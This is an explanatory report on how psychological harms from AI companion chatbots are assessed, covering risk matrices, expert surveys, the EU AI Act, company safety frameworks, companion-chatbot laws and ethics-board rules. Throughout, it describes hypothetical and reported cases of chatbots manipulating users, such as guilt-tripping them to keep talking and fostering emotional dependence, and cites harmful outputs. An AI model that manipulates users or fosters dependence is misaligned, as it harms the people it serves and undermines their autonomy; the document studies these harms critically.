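After a heating pad goes on sale, the manufacturer relies heavily on complaints to check its estimates. Complaints work badly for manipulation, which often succeeds because the victim doesn't notice it, as with the biased writing assistant. The European Commission also recognizes that people may notice a technique and still be unable to resist it.

Loss of autonomy may produce no complaints. CFG argues that people do not feel it as coercion, because they freely choose each interaction and find it satisfying. If so, a companion app could harm many of its users and still get excellent reviews from them.

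Carbon monoxide also harms people without their noticing, but detectors can warn them. A detector for lost autonomy would need a definition of autonomy, which researchers have not agreed on. Assessors would also sometimes have to overrule the user. A widower who would rather talk to his companion app than go to his bridge club may be dependent on it, or he may simply prefer it. If he doesn't think he is being harmed, an assessor needs a good reason to record a harm, such as evidence that he would object if he knew how the app kept him talking.

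Dependence is a partial exception, because some of the people Chandra and colleagues surveyed could describe how a chatbot had drawn them away from the rest of their lives. But they recognised this afterwards, and people who are still content with their chatbot use have little reason to report it.

### Manipulation is certain once someone attempts it

Manipulation meets more of the six conditions than dependence or loss of autonomy does, but its process harm raises a different problem. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves this harm, even when it doesn't change what the person believes or does.

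On this view, likelihood adds nothing to the rating of the process harm. An assessor can ask how likely a hot heating pad is to burn someone, but a chatbot's attempt to manipulate is already a wrong, so the probability of process harm given an attempt is always one.

The assessor can still count attempts. Suppose that in 5% of all conversations, the companion app tries to make the user feel guilty for wanting to leave. That is 100 million attempts a year, or ten for the average user, and the rating is "frequent". If the company cuts the rate to 0.05%, a million attempts remain. The product is still rated "frequent", so the process harm stays in the same place on the grid even though the company has removed 99% of it. A count per thousand conversations would have shown the improvement.

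The severity axis is not much more useful. Without looking at outcomes, an assessor has no injury to grade. The assessor may be able to rank the wrongs themselves, since exploiting a child's grief seems worse than flattering an adult into staying online for five more minutes. But this is a moral ranking, and the size of the damage can't settle it. The assessor also can't predict the damage from the number of attempts, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

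A sceptic can reply that a failed attempt at manipulation harms nobody. If a user laughs at the guilt trip and closes the app, their reasoning is intact, and the chatbot has done something closer to attempted theft than to theft. The sceptic would rate only the outcomes, for which likelihood matters in the normal way. This avoids the problem, but it treats successful manipulation as harmless whenever the victim benefits. A chatbot that tricked someone into a good pension plan would have done them no harm. Many people would find that hard to accept, and the dispute is about ethics, so better data on chatbots won't resolve it.

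### The York case for keeping the existing tools

Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York are more optimistic. They think safety engineers can assess psychological harm by adapting existing methods. They define it broadly as "emotional or mental suffering or distress", which covers everything from passing frustration to a new mental illness. They think a stricter definition, such as one that required a diagnosis, would not reflect what users actually experience.

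They point out that a normal assessment ends by judging whether a system's risks are acceptable, and that the system is safe if they are. A chatbot that sometimes frustrates people can therefore still pass, so the broad definition doesn't make almost every chatbot unsafe.

For the analysis, they cite two decades of progress in mental health data and psychological assessment. They expect engineers to work with mental health professionals, as engineers worked with other specialists when they began to assess environmental damage. They also see a precedent in social media regulation. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological".

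The broad definition works well for the first step, listing hazards, because it picks up problems before anyone is ill enough for a diagnosis. The filter is weaker because engineers need estimates of a risk's likelihood and severity to decide whether it is acceptable, and these are very hard to obtain for the companion app. A limit on the severity of each case would let through all 2 million mild cases, while a limit on total severity would require weights that nobody has.

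Fearnley and Habli (2025) acknowledge in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk and that engineers have to make value judgements based on existing good practice. Companion chatbot makers have had only a few years to develop such practice, compared with decades for the car and nuclear industries.

The existing tools also suit some psychological harms better than others. Fearnley and colleagues illustrate their method with a bow-tie diagram, which charts the causes and consequences of one unwanted event. Their example is toxic output, the easiest case because testers can identify and count each instance. When Google's Gemini told a user "Please die" in answer to a question about grandparents, the harm could be traced to one message on a known date. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave three chatbots a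 set of prompts about eating disorders, and 23% of the prompts produced harmful content. Emotional dependence develops in the user, so a tester can't find it by sending a chatbot a list of prompts.

### What the York line leaves out

Fearnley and colleagues would leave out systemic harms, meaning broad damage to communities and institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. Their practical reason is that engineers can't identify or estimate these harms with their usual techniques, because the harms are indirect, take a long time to appear and depend on politics, culture and the economy. Their conceptual reason is that including them would make "safety" mean avoiding anything bad. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers.

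The conceptual reason is persuasive. The practical one would also rule out emotional dependence, which is often indirect and slow and depends on a user's family, health and work. It would also rule out another of the paper's examples, in which an automated assistant handles the easy patients and leaves doctors with only the difficult ones, which may burn them out. A psychologist can at least examine a dependent user or an exhausted doctor, while nobody can examine a whole society in the same way, but this real difference is one of degree.

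Dependence mostly falls within their definition of psychological harm. They discuss Setzer's case as an example of such harm, and Fearnley and Habli later list over-dependence among the threats to mental well-being. But the definition refers to suffering or distress, and a dependent user may feel neither. It is unclear, for example, whether the definition covers the widower who has happily given up his friends.

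Fearnley and colleagues mostly leave loss of autonomy out of psychological harm. They give the erosion of "mental autonomy" as an example of systemic harm, although one person can lose autonomy without any damage to society. They treat manipulation as a source of psychological harm, so it counts only when it leads to suffering, and the harm of being manipulated is not counted in itself. Yet they include "cognitive atrophy", the decline of mental abilities, which can be as painless as a loss of autonomy. What they include as psychological harm therefore doesn't seem to depend on either distress or the number of people affected.

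The authors would still address what they leave out, but under "ethical AI", a wider category in which safety is necessary but not sufficient. The label matters because, as Fearnley and Habli point out, a field's boundaries influence which risks get priority and funding. A company that assesses safety thoroughly and ethics loosely could approve a companion app that makes people content but steadily less able to think for themselves.

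The authors also misdescribe Article 5 of the AI Act, which they quote as forbidding systems intended to distort behaviour where "physical or psychological harms are likely to occur". Those words come from a recital in the 2021 proposal, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* reproduces. The later paper by Fearnley and Habli also says Article 5 refers to "physical or psychological harm", but the adopted version does not contain that phrase.

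Article 5 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Intent to distort behaviour is no longer necessary if the technique has that effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an online guide to the law, still lists material distortion and significant harm as requirements.

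The error doesn't defeat the York argument, because Recital 29 names psychological health among the interests that a significant harm can damage. But the final text gives less support to a low threshold for harm and more to including autonomy. An impaired ability to decide is now part of the offence, but significant harm is also required. If the companion app's guilt trips kept people talking for ten minutes longer than they wanted and did nothing worse, the ban would probably not apply.

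## How do current AI risk frameworks and laws rate these harms?

Most current schemes for rating AI risks describe severity in terms of deaths, money and damage to institutions. An assessor rating emotional dependence or loss of autonomy usually has to convert it into one of these first, and the conversion affects how the harm ranks. Laws vary more. The EU's AI Act recognizes psychological harm but has no scale for it, California requires companies to count crisis referrals, and Chinese regulators have proposed that companies assess how dependent their users are.

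### Severity levels in three rating schemes

Microsoft's online guide to harms modelling, written for software teams, names psychological and social harms more directly than most schemes. It lists emotional and psychological injury as a type of harm, with examples including overreliance on automation and addiction, and puts manipulation under damage to social and democratic structures. Teams using the guide consider four factors for each harm: severity (how acutely it affects well-being), scale (how widely people experience it), probability, and frequency (how often a person experiences it).

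Each year, the companion app from the previous section leaves 10,000 of its 10 million users severely dependent and 2 million slightly less confident. Because the guide treats severity and scale as separate factors, the team can record the dependence as high in severity and small in scale, and the loss of confidence as low in severity and large in scale. But the guide explains each factor with a question and doesn't define levels, so two teams could agree on the facts and still give different ratings.

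*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a much more detailed scheme, borrowed from nuclear power and spaceflight, in which the assessor breaks a scenario into steps and estimates the probability of each one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a companion app's model learns to discourage users from leaving. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the company fails to notice, and if both happen, there is a 20% chance that 10,000 people become severely dependent within a year. Multiplying the three gives a 1% chance of the whole scenario. The numbers may be guesses, but the assessor has to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each step, so a critic can see which guess to dispute.

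The assessor then assigns the scenario one of nine likelihood levels, from better than one in ten to less than one in a trillion, and one of six harm severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is still a risk matrix, but likelihood always means the chance that an outcome of that severity occurs within the chosen period, so a company couldn't lower its rating by counting conversations instead of users.

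The severity scale suits psychological harm less well than the likelihood scale does. Wisakanto and colleagues define severity levels along dimensions such as deaths, economic damage and environmental damage, and suggest structured expert judgement for intangible effects such as erosion of trust. To rate a case in which 10,000 people become dependent on an AI system, an assessor would have to convert that dependence into deaths or dollars, or else pick a level by judgement.

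Social harm gets more attention. The assessor can assign each scenario to broad categories that include "social fabric erosion" and "public health disintegration", and can model how small harms add up across mass use, which suits the 2 million mild cases. The assessor still has to decide how much social erosion is as bad as a given number of deaths, because the categories only identify the kind of harm.

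*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid numerical severities. It argues that precise scores for harm are often arbitrary, and cites evidence that curators of an AI incident database often rate the same incident differently. Its method uses incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies, which human annotators have labelled by type of harm. The method needs only an order of severity to calculate a score for each type of harm. This score is a variant of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, and describes whether harms cluster in a few severity levels or spread evenly across them. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the paper concludes that these need the most urgent attention.

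This does not fully solve the problem with ordinal scales. According to Vei and colleagues, when the data are only ranked, their score is a linear transformation of an older one, the Criticality Index. That index is an average of ranks, which treats every step between levels as equal, so ten moderate incidents can score the same as five trivial and five grave ones. Vei and colleagues also present the strong correlation between the two scores as support for their method, but two scores related in this way have to correlate.

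The choice of data is a bigger problem for dependence and autonomy. Incident reports, like complaints, miss harms that users don't notice. They also don't show how many people used the same product without harm. The method is probably better at ranking publicized harms than private ones.

### How 272 experts rated 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranked psychological risks alongside weapons, fraud and job losses. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications.

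Two of the 24 risks are especially relevant here. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI and weaker social ties, as well as practical mistakes such as trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people handing key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control. The study's public summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says this could leave people less able to shape a fulfilling life. Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. For overreliance, 111 experts claimed it, and for loss of agency, 127 did.

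For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for a world in which companies and governments carry on as now, and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The levels had descriptions in ten areas of harm, four of which appear here in shortened form:

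| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No restrictions or limited ones | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant restrictions on thousands of people | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
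| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Complete abolition of rights | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

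The other six areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, discrimination and democratic norms. There is no column for psychological harm. This seems to be an oversight, since the scale was meant to apply to physical, financial, psychological and societal harm, according to the study's supplement.

The researchers then calculated a mean severity for each risk by weighting each severity level's number by its probability. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor harm, 30% of substantial harm, 15% of severe harm and 5% of catastrophe. Its expected severity is 2.55.

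Experts scored dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks highest, with a mean of 3.49 each if current practices continue. Overreliance ranked 20th out of 24 risks. Loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often chose as a top concern. Even with mitigations, experts gave overreliance and loss of agency each a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

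A chance above 5% that overreliance does harm on the scale of a million deaths is startling. Saeri and colleagues say that such figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The ranking of the risks may be more reliable than the percentages, but only if the scale is consistent across different kinds of harm.

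### What the missing column does to the ranking

The rubric has no obvious place for the harm to the companion app's 10,000 severely dependent users. If none of them suffers more than a minor injury or loses much money, the harm is "negligible" in both the physical and financial columns. If one of them dies by suicide, the harm is "substantial" in the physical column, two levels higher. According to MIT FutureTech, experts had to use the highest level that applied when several types of harm were possible, so the one death would set the rating regardless of the harm to the other 9,999 users. An expert could stretch the human-rights column to cover dependence, but its descriptions concern restrictions and violations of rights, and dependence is not obviously either.

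The experts made such conversions in their written comments. One who rated overreliance cited lawyers who had used briefs containing AI fabrications in court, which could easily cost $10,000 in a single case. Another, rating loss of agency, also cited losses of more than $10,000. A third gave a 10% chance of severe harm from loss of agency, partly because daily use of AI as a conversational partner or therapist might lead to more suicides. These examples cover only the effects of overreliance and loss of agency that can be counted in money or deaths.

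When the researchers asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, without using the rubric, overreliance ranked eighth, up from 20th with it. One expert who chose it described a silent erosion of critical judgement that reinforces itself and is very hard to reverse, a kind of harm that none of the ten columns covers.

The missing column may not explain the whole difference. Only people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity, while everyone could choose it as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may seem more striking, or that experts may care about things the rubric doesn't fully capture. People may also choose their top concerns partly by how likely or neglected a problem is. The study can't separate these explanations, but the written comments make it plausible that the rubric contributed.

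The researchers were more cautious about the welfare of AI systems, another of the 24 risks with the same defect. The rubric had no column for harm to an AI, so experts were told to use the human-rights column and adjust it, which several found difficult. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low rating as a judgement that it was unimportant. Emotional dependence deserves a similar warning, because the rubric has no column for purely psychological harm either. The case is weaker for dependence, since it can also lead to deaths and financial losses, which the rubric counts.

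Adding a column for psychological harm would require deciding how much of it equals a given number of deaths. The existing columns already rely on similar decisions. For example, a privacy breach affecting a million people and an accident that kills 99 are both rated "substantial". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions at the same level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also say that people may find it easier to picture security disasters than gradual social changes, which could bias the estimates. This bias would probably lower the ratings of slow harms such as dependence.

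Suppose a new column rated 10,000 cases of severe dependence as "substantial". The companion app would get the same rating whether or not anyone died. If that level instead required a million cases, the app would get a lower rating unless someone died. Both choices are defensible, and where overreliance ranks depends partly on which one the researchers make. They warn that small changes to the descriptions could move individual risks across their 10% line for catastrophe.

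Like other calculations with ranks, the mean severity can also hide large differences in expected harm. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm has a mean of 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. In financial terms, the first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. The study reports the chance of catastrophe separately, which helps with extreme risks but not with dependence, where the main concern is large numbers of non-fatal cases.

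The low rank of overreliance is therefore evidence that specialists expect it to cause less death, financial loss and institutional damage than most other AI risks. It gives little information about how much loneliness, distress or lost independence they expect. A company that set its priorities by this ranking would need to estimate those harms separately.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, as safety engineers do, but it doesn't provide severity levels or a matrix. Its fullest risk-management duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education. Companion chatbots are not one of the high-risk categories. The Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties to 2027, according to the trade publication PPC Land's article *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

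For most companion apps, Article 5's ban on manipulative techniques matters more. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, authorities judge case by case whether the ban's "significant harm" condition is met. They should consider the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, scale and intensity, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether the harm is lasting or reversible. One example in the guidelines is a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, possibly leading to suicidal behaviour.

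These factors fit dependence better than a scale based on deaths and dollar losses does. Authorities can consider the months over which dependence develops, how lonely the user is and how hard it is to stop. But the guidelines give no levels or weights, so authorities can disagree about borderline cases. If an app leaves adults mildly dependent for several years and all of them recover within a month of deleting it, one authority could stress the duration and another the recovery. Courts resolve such disagreements by building up precedents over years, but a company deciding whether to release a feature needs an answer sooner.

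A different part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers have to assess "systemic risks", meaning risks with society-wide effects. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. An AI-run campaign to mislead voters clearly fits this description, while a chatbot that makes one user feel guilty for logging off does not, although it might if it did the same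 to 10 million users. Emotional dependence is not one of the four risks. The Code mentions public mental health among examples of other systemic risks, which signatories have to assess only if they identify them as systemic for their own model.

For each systemic risk, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Code lets them express the result as a qualitative score such as "moderate", as a matrix with verbal categories, or as a matrix with ranges of probability and of damage in euros. It therefore allows the kinds of matrix whose faults Cox described. The euro version would suit a cyberattack, but for manipulation it would count only financial losses, and a voter whom a chatbot deceived into changing sides may have none.

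Signatories must also define risk tiers in advance to decide when a risk is too high. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A provider might set a tier at the point where its model changes people's minds more often than a skilled human persuader does. Researchers can test for that capability without measuring harm directly. But a model's persuasive ability may not match the harm it causes, since a very persuasive model could convince people to see a doctor, and a clumsy one could still exploit a few vulnerable users.

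The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and in March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it would investigate and fine the models' providers, PPC Land reports. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model usually falls outside this part of the law. The model's provider has to consider manipulation, but the start-up chooses the character's personality, the notifications and how the character replies when a user says goodbye.

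### The laboratories' own frameworks

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection. These frameworks mostly concern disasters and treat manipulation inconsistently.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion on four risk levels. At the highest, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. The revised framework covers only risks of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be instantaneous or irremediable. Emotional dependence develops slowly and people can often recover from it, so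 it would not qualify even if it affected millions.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. Like the EU Code's similar definition, this excludes a product that makes people lonelier without anyone intending it. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but not for manipulation.

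Companies may still test for harms that these frameworks leave out. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such tests check whether a model responds well to signs of unhealthy attachment, for example by encouraging the user to have contact with other people. They are useful, but a model could pass all of them and still leave some users dependent, because the tests score the model's replies and not what happens to users over months.

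Keeping these harms out of the main frameworks also affects what a company has to do about a bad result. If a model crosses a threshold for biological weapons, the company is committed to specific safeguards before release. It has no comparable commitment for a poor score on emotional reliance, so managers can weigh that score against the product's popularity. There are reasonable grounds for treating a possible epidemic more strictly, but the difference comes from how the frameworks define severe harm, and a company can apply that definition without estimating the total harm from dependence.

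### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts and must remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

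The law requires little measurement. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking, but they do not have to measure dependence, withdrawal or manipulation. Earlier versions of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, and would have required operators to report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide.

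The number of referrals is also hard to interpret. An operator that reports 50,000 might have many users in crisis, a sensitive detector or a very large app. If the number doubles, more users may be in crisis or the operator may have become better at detecting them. Dividing referrals by the number of users would correct for the app's size, but it wouldn't separate changes in users' wellbeing from changes in detection. An assessor therefore couldn't use the figure as the likelihood of harm in a risk matrix.

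In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that come closer to measuring dependence. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. They could not design a service with the goal of replacing social contact, and would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. A service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a safety assessment covering, among other things, how long people use it and how it identifies those at high risk.

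Such assessments would produce data that neither the California reports nor the European rules require. They would also reduce users' privacy, since a provider can judge a user's emotional state only by analysing intimate conversations. Providers would have a reason to find little dependence, because each case they find creates a duty to intervene. The draft does not specify a questionnaire or a cut-off score, so different providers' figures might not be comparable. One provider could count anyone who talks to a companion for three hours a day as dependent, while another could count only people who have tried to stop and failed.

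## How do ethics review boards judge psychological risk?

Ethics review boards, the committees that must approve research on people, have had to judge psychological harm since the 1970s. In the United States, they are called institutional review boards (IRBs). They have to consider distress and damaged relationships as well as physical injury. They compare the risks of a study with those of ordinary life, rather than converting harms into deaths or dollars as many AI risk schemes do.

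### The minimal-risk rule

The US rule, 45 CFR 46, covers research that the federal government conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Its current text, *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017), classes a study as "minimal risk" if the probability and size of the harm or discomfort it might cause are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

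The US National Science Foundation (NSF) explains in its guidance on social and behavioural research that the potential for harm is the likelihood of the harm multiplied by its degree. The degree depends on the kind of harm, how long it lasts, how intense it is and whether it is reversible. Cox applies the same multiplication to fuel leaks, and boards have no unit for distress either. But a board only has to decide whether the study is worse than the benchmark, which is easier than giving each a number. For example, it can conclude that a questionnaire about exam stress is less upsetting than an exam.

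The rating affects how much scrutiny a study gets. If a study is minimal risk and of a type on a government list, one experienced reviewer can approve it without a board meeting. The board can also waive informed consent, but only for minimal-risk research that could not practicably be done without the waiver. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and participants should get an explanation afterwards where appropriate. Other countries set similar limits. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (2025) found that all the guidelines it examined allow waivers only if the risk is no more than minimal.

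Some research is exempt from most of the rule, including "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree to take part, such as having them play an online game. The interventions must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing.

A board can still approve a study that poses more than minimal risk. It must find that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining ones are reasonable given the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. The rule gives no formula for weighing these. A therapy trial that asks people to relive an assault might pass because it could help them, while an equally upsetting study of advertising slogans probably would not.

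The board should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings. For example, if researchers learn which chatbot arguments change people's votes, the board should not consider that a political campaign might use the results. Much social harm therefore falls outside what the board considers, as it does for Fearnley and colleagues.

### Whose daily life is the benchmark?

Daily life is much riskier for some people than for others. NSF describes two ways to deal with this. Under the relative standard, the board compares the study's risks with those in the daily lives of people like the participants. Under the uniform standard, it compares them with those in the daily lives of normal, healthy people.

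A problem with the relative standard is that a frightening experiment could count as minimal risk for someone who lives with a violent partner, because fear is part of their daily life, but not for their neighbour. Lanphear, Paulson and Beirne (2006), in *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards*, object to exposing children from violent or polluted neighbourhoods to greater research risks than other children, which they regard as a "double jeopardy". Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, points out that a daily-life standard would seem to permit enormous risks to children in war zones.

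South Africa's Medical Research Council closed this gap with guidelines, described by Wendler, that refer to the daily lives of people "in a stable society". The general US definition has no such phrase, although the separate definition for research on prisoners refers to "healthy persons". *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (Levine, Genel and colleagues, 2011) reports that in 2005 a federal advisory committee recommended a benchmark for children based on the daily life of "normal, average, healthy children living in safe environments". Universities can also set the benchmark themselves, and the University of Washington's *minimal risk* policy uses an absolute standard.

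The uniform standard sets the benchmark at what healthy people ordinarily go through, but the board still has to estimate how the study would affect its actual participants. Asking how someone spent Christmas is trivial for most people but may be painful for a recent widower, so the board should compare the widower's likely distress with that benchmark. The choice between the uniform and relative standards also matters for companion chatbots. If lonely users are miserable on most evenings, an app that keeps them equally miserable meets the relative standard but may fail the uniform one.

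A risk isn't acceptable just because it is common. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, considers three alternatives to daily risks as a benchmark for research that doesn't benefit the children in it. Routine medical examinations are well documented, but children undergo them for their own benefit. Charity work benefits others, as this research does, but babies don't take part in it. The risks that parents impose for a child's moral education vary too much between families to serve as a benchmark. Binik's example is John Stuart Mill, whose father taught him Greek from the age of three. Mill became a great philosopher, but he blamed the training for a severe depression at twenty.

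Binik defends the risks of daily life as the benchmark for minimal risk because people accept them in a reasonable trade-off between safety and the ability to pursue a meaningful life. This reasoning fits driving to see a friend better than it fits online insults or manipulative advertising, which people mostly put up with because they can't avoid them. If those count as part of daily life, a fair amount of manipulation would qualify as minimal risk.

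Some institutions add their own tests. The University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* page requires that a project cause no more stress than everyday life, and that it not cause or attempt to cause a significant long-term negative change in participants' behaviour, including their attitudes to themselves and others. The second test could cover emotional dependence even in people who feel no distress.

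### What a board does with a study that may distress people

Suppose a psychologist wants to give 100 lonely adults a companion chatbot for four weeks and compare them with 100 others on a waiting list. Some participants may become attached to the chatbot and be upset when they lose access to it. The psychologist has to describe such risks in the application to the ethics review board. Diné College's *Minimal Risk* (2024), for example, asks researchers to consider both the likelihood and the severity of psychological harm.

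Many applications assess psychological risk poorly. *Risk Assessment of Medical Study Procedures in the Documents Submitted to a Research Ethics Committee* (Happo, Keränen and colleagues, 2020) examined 349 study plans that a Finnish committee received between 2009 and 2013. The plans contained 1,510 procedures, such as blood tests and interviews. Researchers had assessed the physical risks of 350 procedures and the psychological risks of only 98, even though a bare statement that there was no risk counted as an assessment. Of the 379 procedures that involved no physical contact or exercise, such as questionnaires and psychological treatments, they had assessed the psychological risks of 31. Happo and colleagues did not check how many of the omitted risks were real, and a questionnaire about diet may not need a discussion of distress. But a board that relies on such documents will often have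 to guess at the psychological risks.

Next, the psychologist screens participants. She might exclude anyone with recent suicidal thoughts or a history of psychosis, and the board can let researchers ask about these before the full consent procedure. The board must see extra safeguards for participants who are easily pressured, such as people with impaired decision-making. Screening protects people, but it makes the results less useful for judging a product. If the study excludes the people the chatbot is most likely to hurt, it will probably underestimate the harm to the general public, who can download the app without screening.

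The board then checks the consent form, which must begin with the most important information, describe the foreseeable risks, and state that people can refuse or leave at any time without penalty. A specific warning such as "Some people may miss the chatbot when the study ends" is more useful to a lonely person deciding whether to join than "You may experience some discomfort," which is accurate but too vague to help much. If the study is more than minimal risk, the form must also explain whether treatment or compensation is available for an injury.

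A distress protocol sets out what staff will do if a participant becomes upset. An interviewer might pause, ask whether the person wants to continue, and offer a counsellor's number. If a participant mentions suicide, a clinician might call them that day. The federal rule doesn't prescribe these steps, but a board can require them as part of its duty to ensure researchers minimize risks.

Stopping rules specify when an individual or the whole study should stop. A participant might have to leave if their score on a depression questionnaire rises by a set amount. To decide whether to stop the whole study, the psychologist needs the waiting list as a baseline. If 4% of lonely adults get that much worse in any month, about four of the 100 chatbot users will do so even if the chatbot is harmless. A rule that stopped the study after three cases would therefore probably stop a study of a harmless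 chatbot. Twelve cases among the chatbot users, against four on the waiting list, would be a good reason to pause. The board can also suspend or end its approval if a study is associated with unexpected serious harm.

Applying these rules requires someone to look at the data before the study ends. The board must check that the study has adequate safety monitoring where appropriate, and large trials often assign this monitoring to an independent committee. Researchers must promptly report unanticipated problems that involve risks to participants or others. The board reviews most studies above minimal risk at least once a year.

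At the end of the study, researchers debrief participants by explaining its purpose and correcting any deception. If the psychologist had secretly programmed the chatbot to discourage goodbyes, participants would learn this during the debriefing. Follow-up matters more for dependence than for most kinds of distress, because some of the harm may appear only after participants stop using the chatbot. A call a month later could detect harm that a questionnaire on the last day would miss.

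### How consistently boards rate risk

Boards that follow the same procedure can still reach different ratings. Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004), in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, surveyed 188 randomly selected chairs of US boards by telephone and asked them to rate procedures in research on children. The US rules for children have an intermediate category, a "minor increase over minimal risk". These are some of the answers:

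| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal risk |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% |
| Drawing 10 ml of blood weekly for six months | 15% | 51% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% |

Another 27% of the chairs rated the allergy test as more than a minor increase over minimal risk. They agreed most about a single blood draw, which 19% still rated above minimal risk. The chairs answered alone, and a full board might have corrected some of them. But agreement could well be worse for most psychological experiments, because the data on their harms is much poorer than the data on the harms of these common medical procedures.

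Levine and colleagues describe the effect of such disagreement on a national trial of whether oral insulin could prevent diabetes in children at high risk. The coordinating centre's board and 13 others approved the trial. Another board objected, partly because it thought the sugar in a screening test might be dangerous. The investigator replied that a 35-kilogram child would swallow 61 grams of glucose in the test, while a medium orange drink at McDonald's contained 64 grams. The board approved the study six months after the investigator first submitted it.

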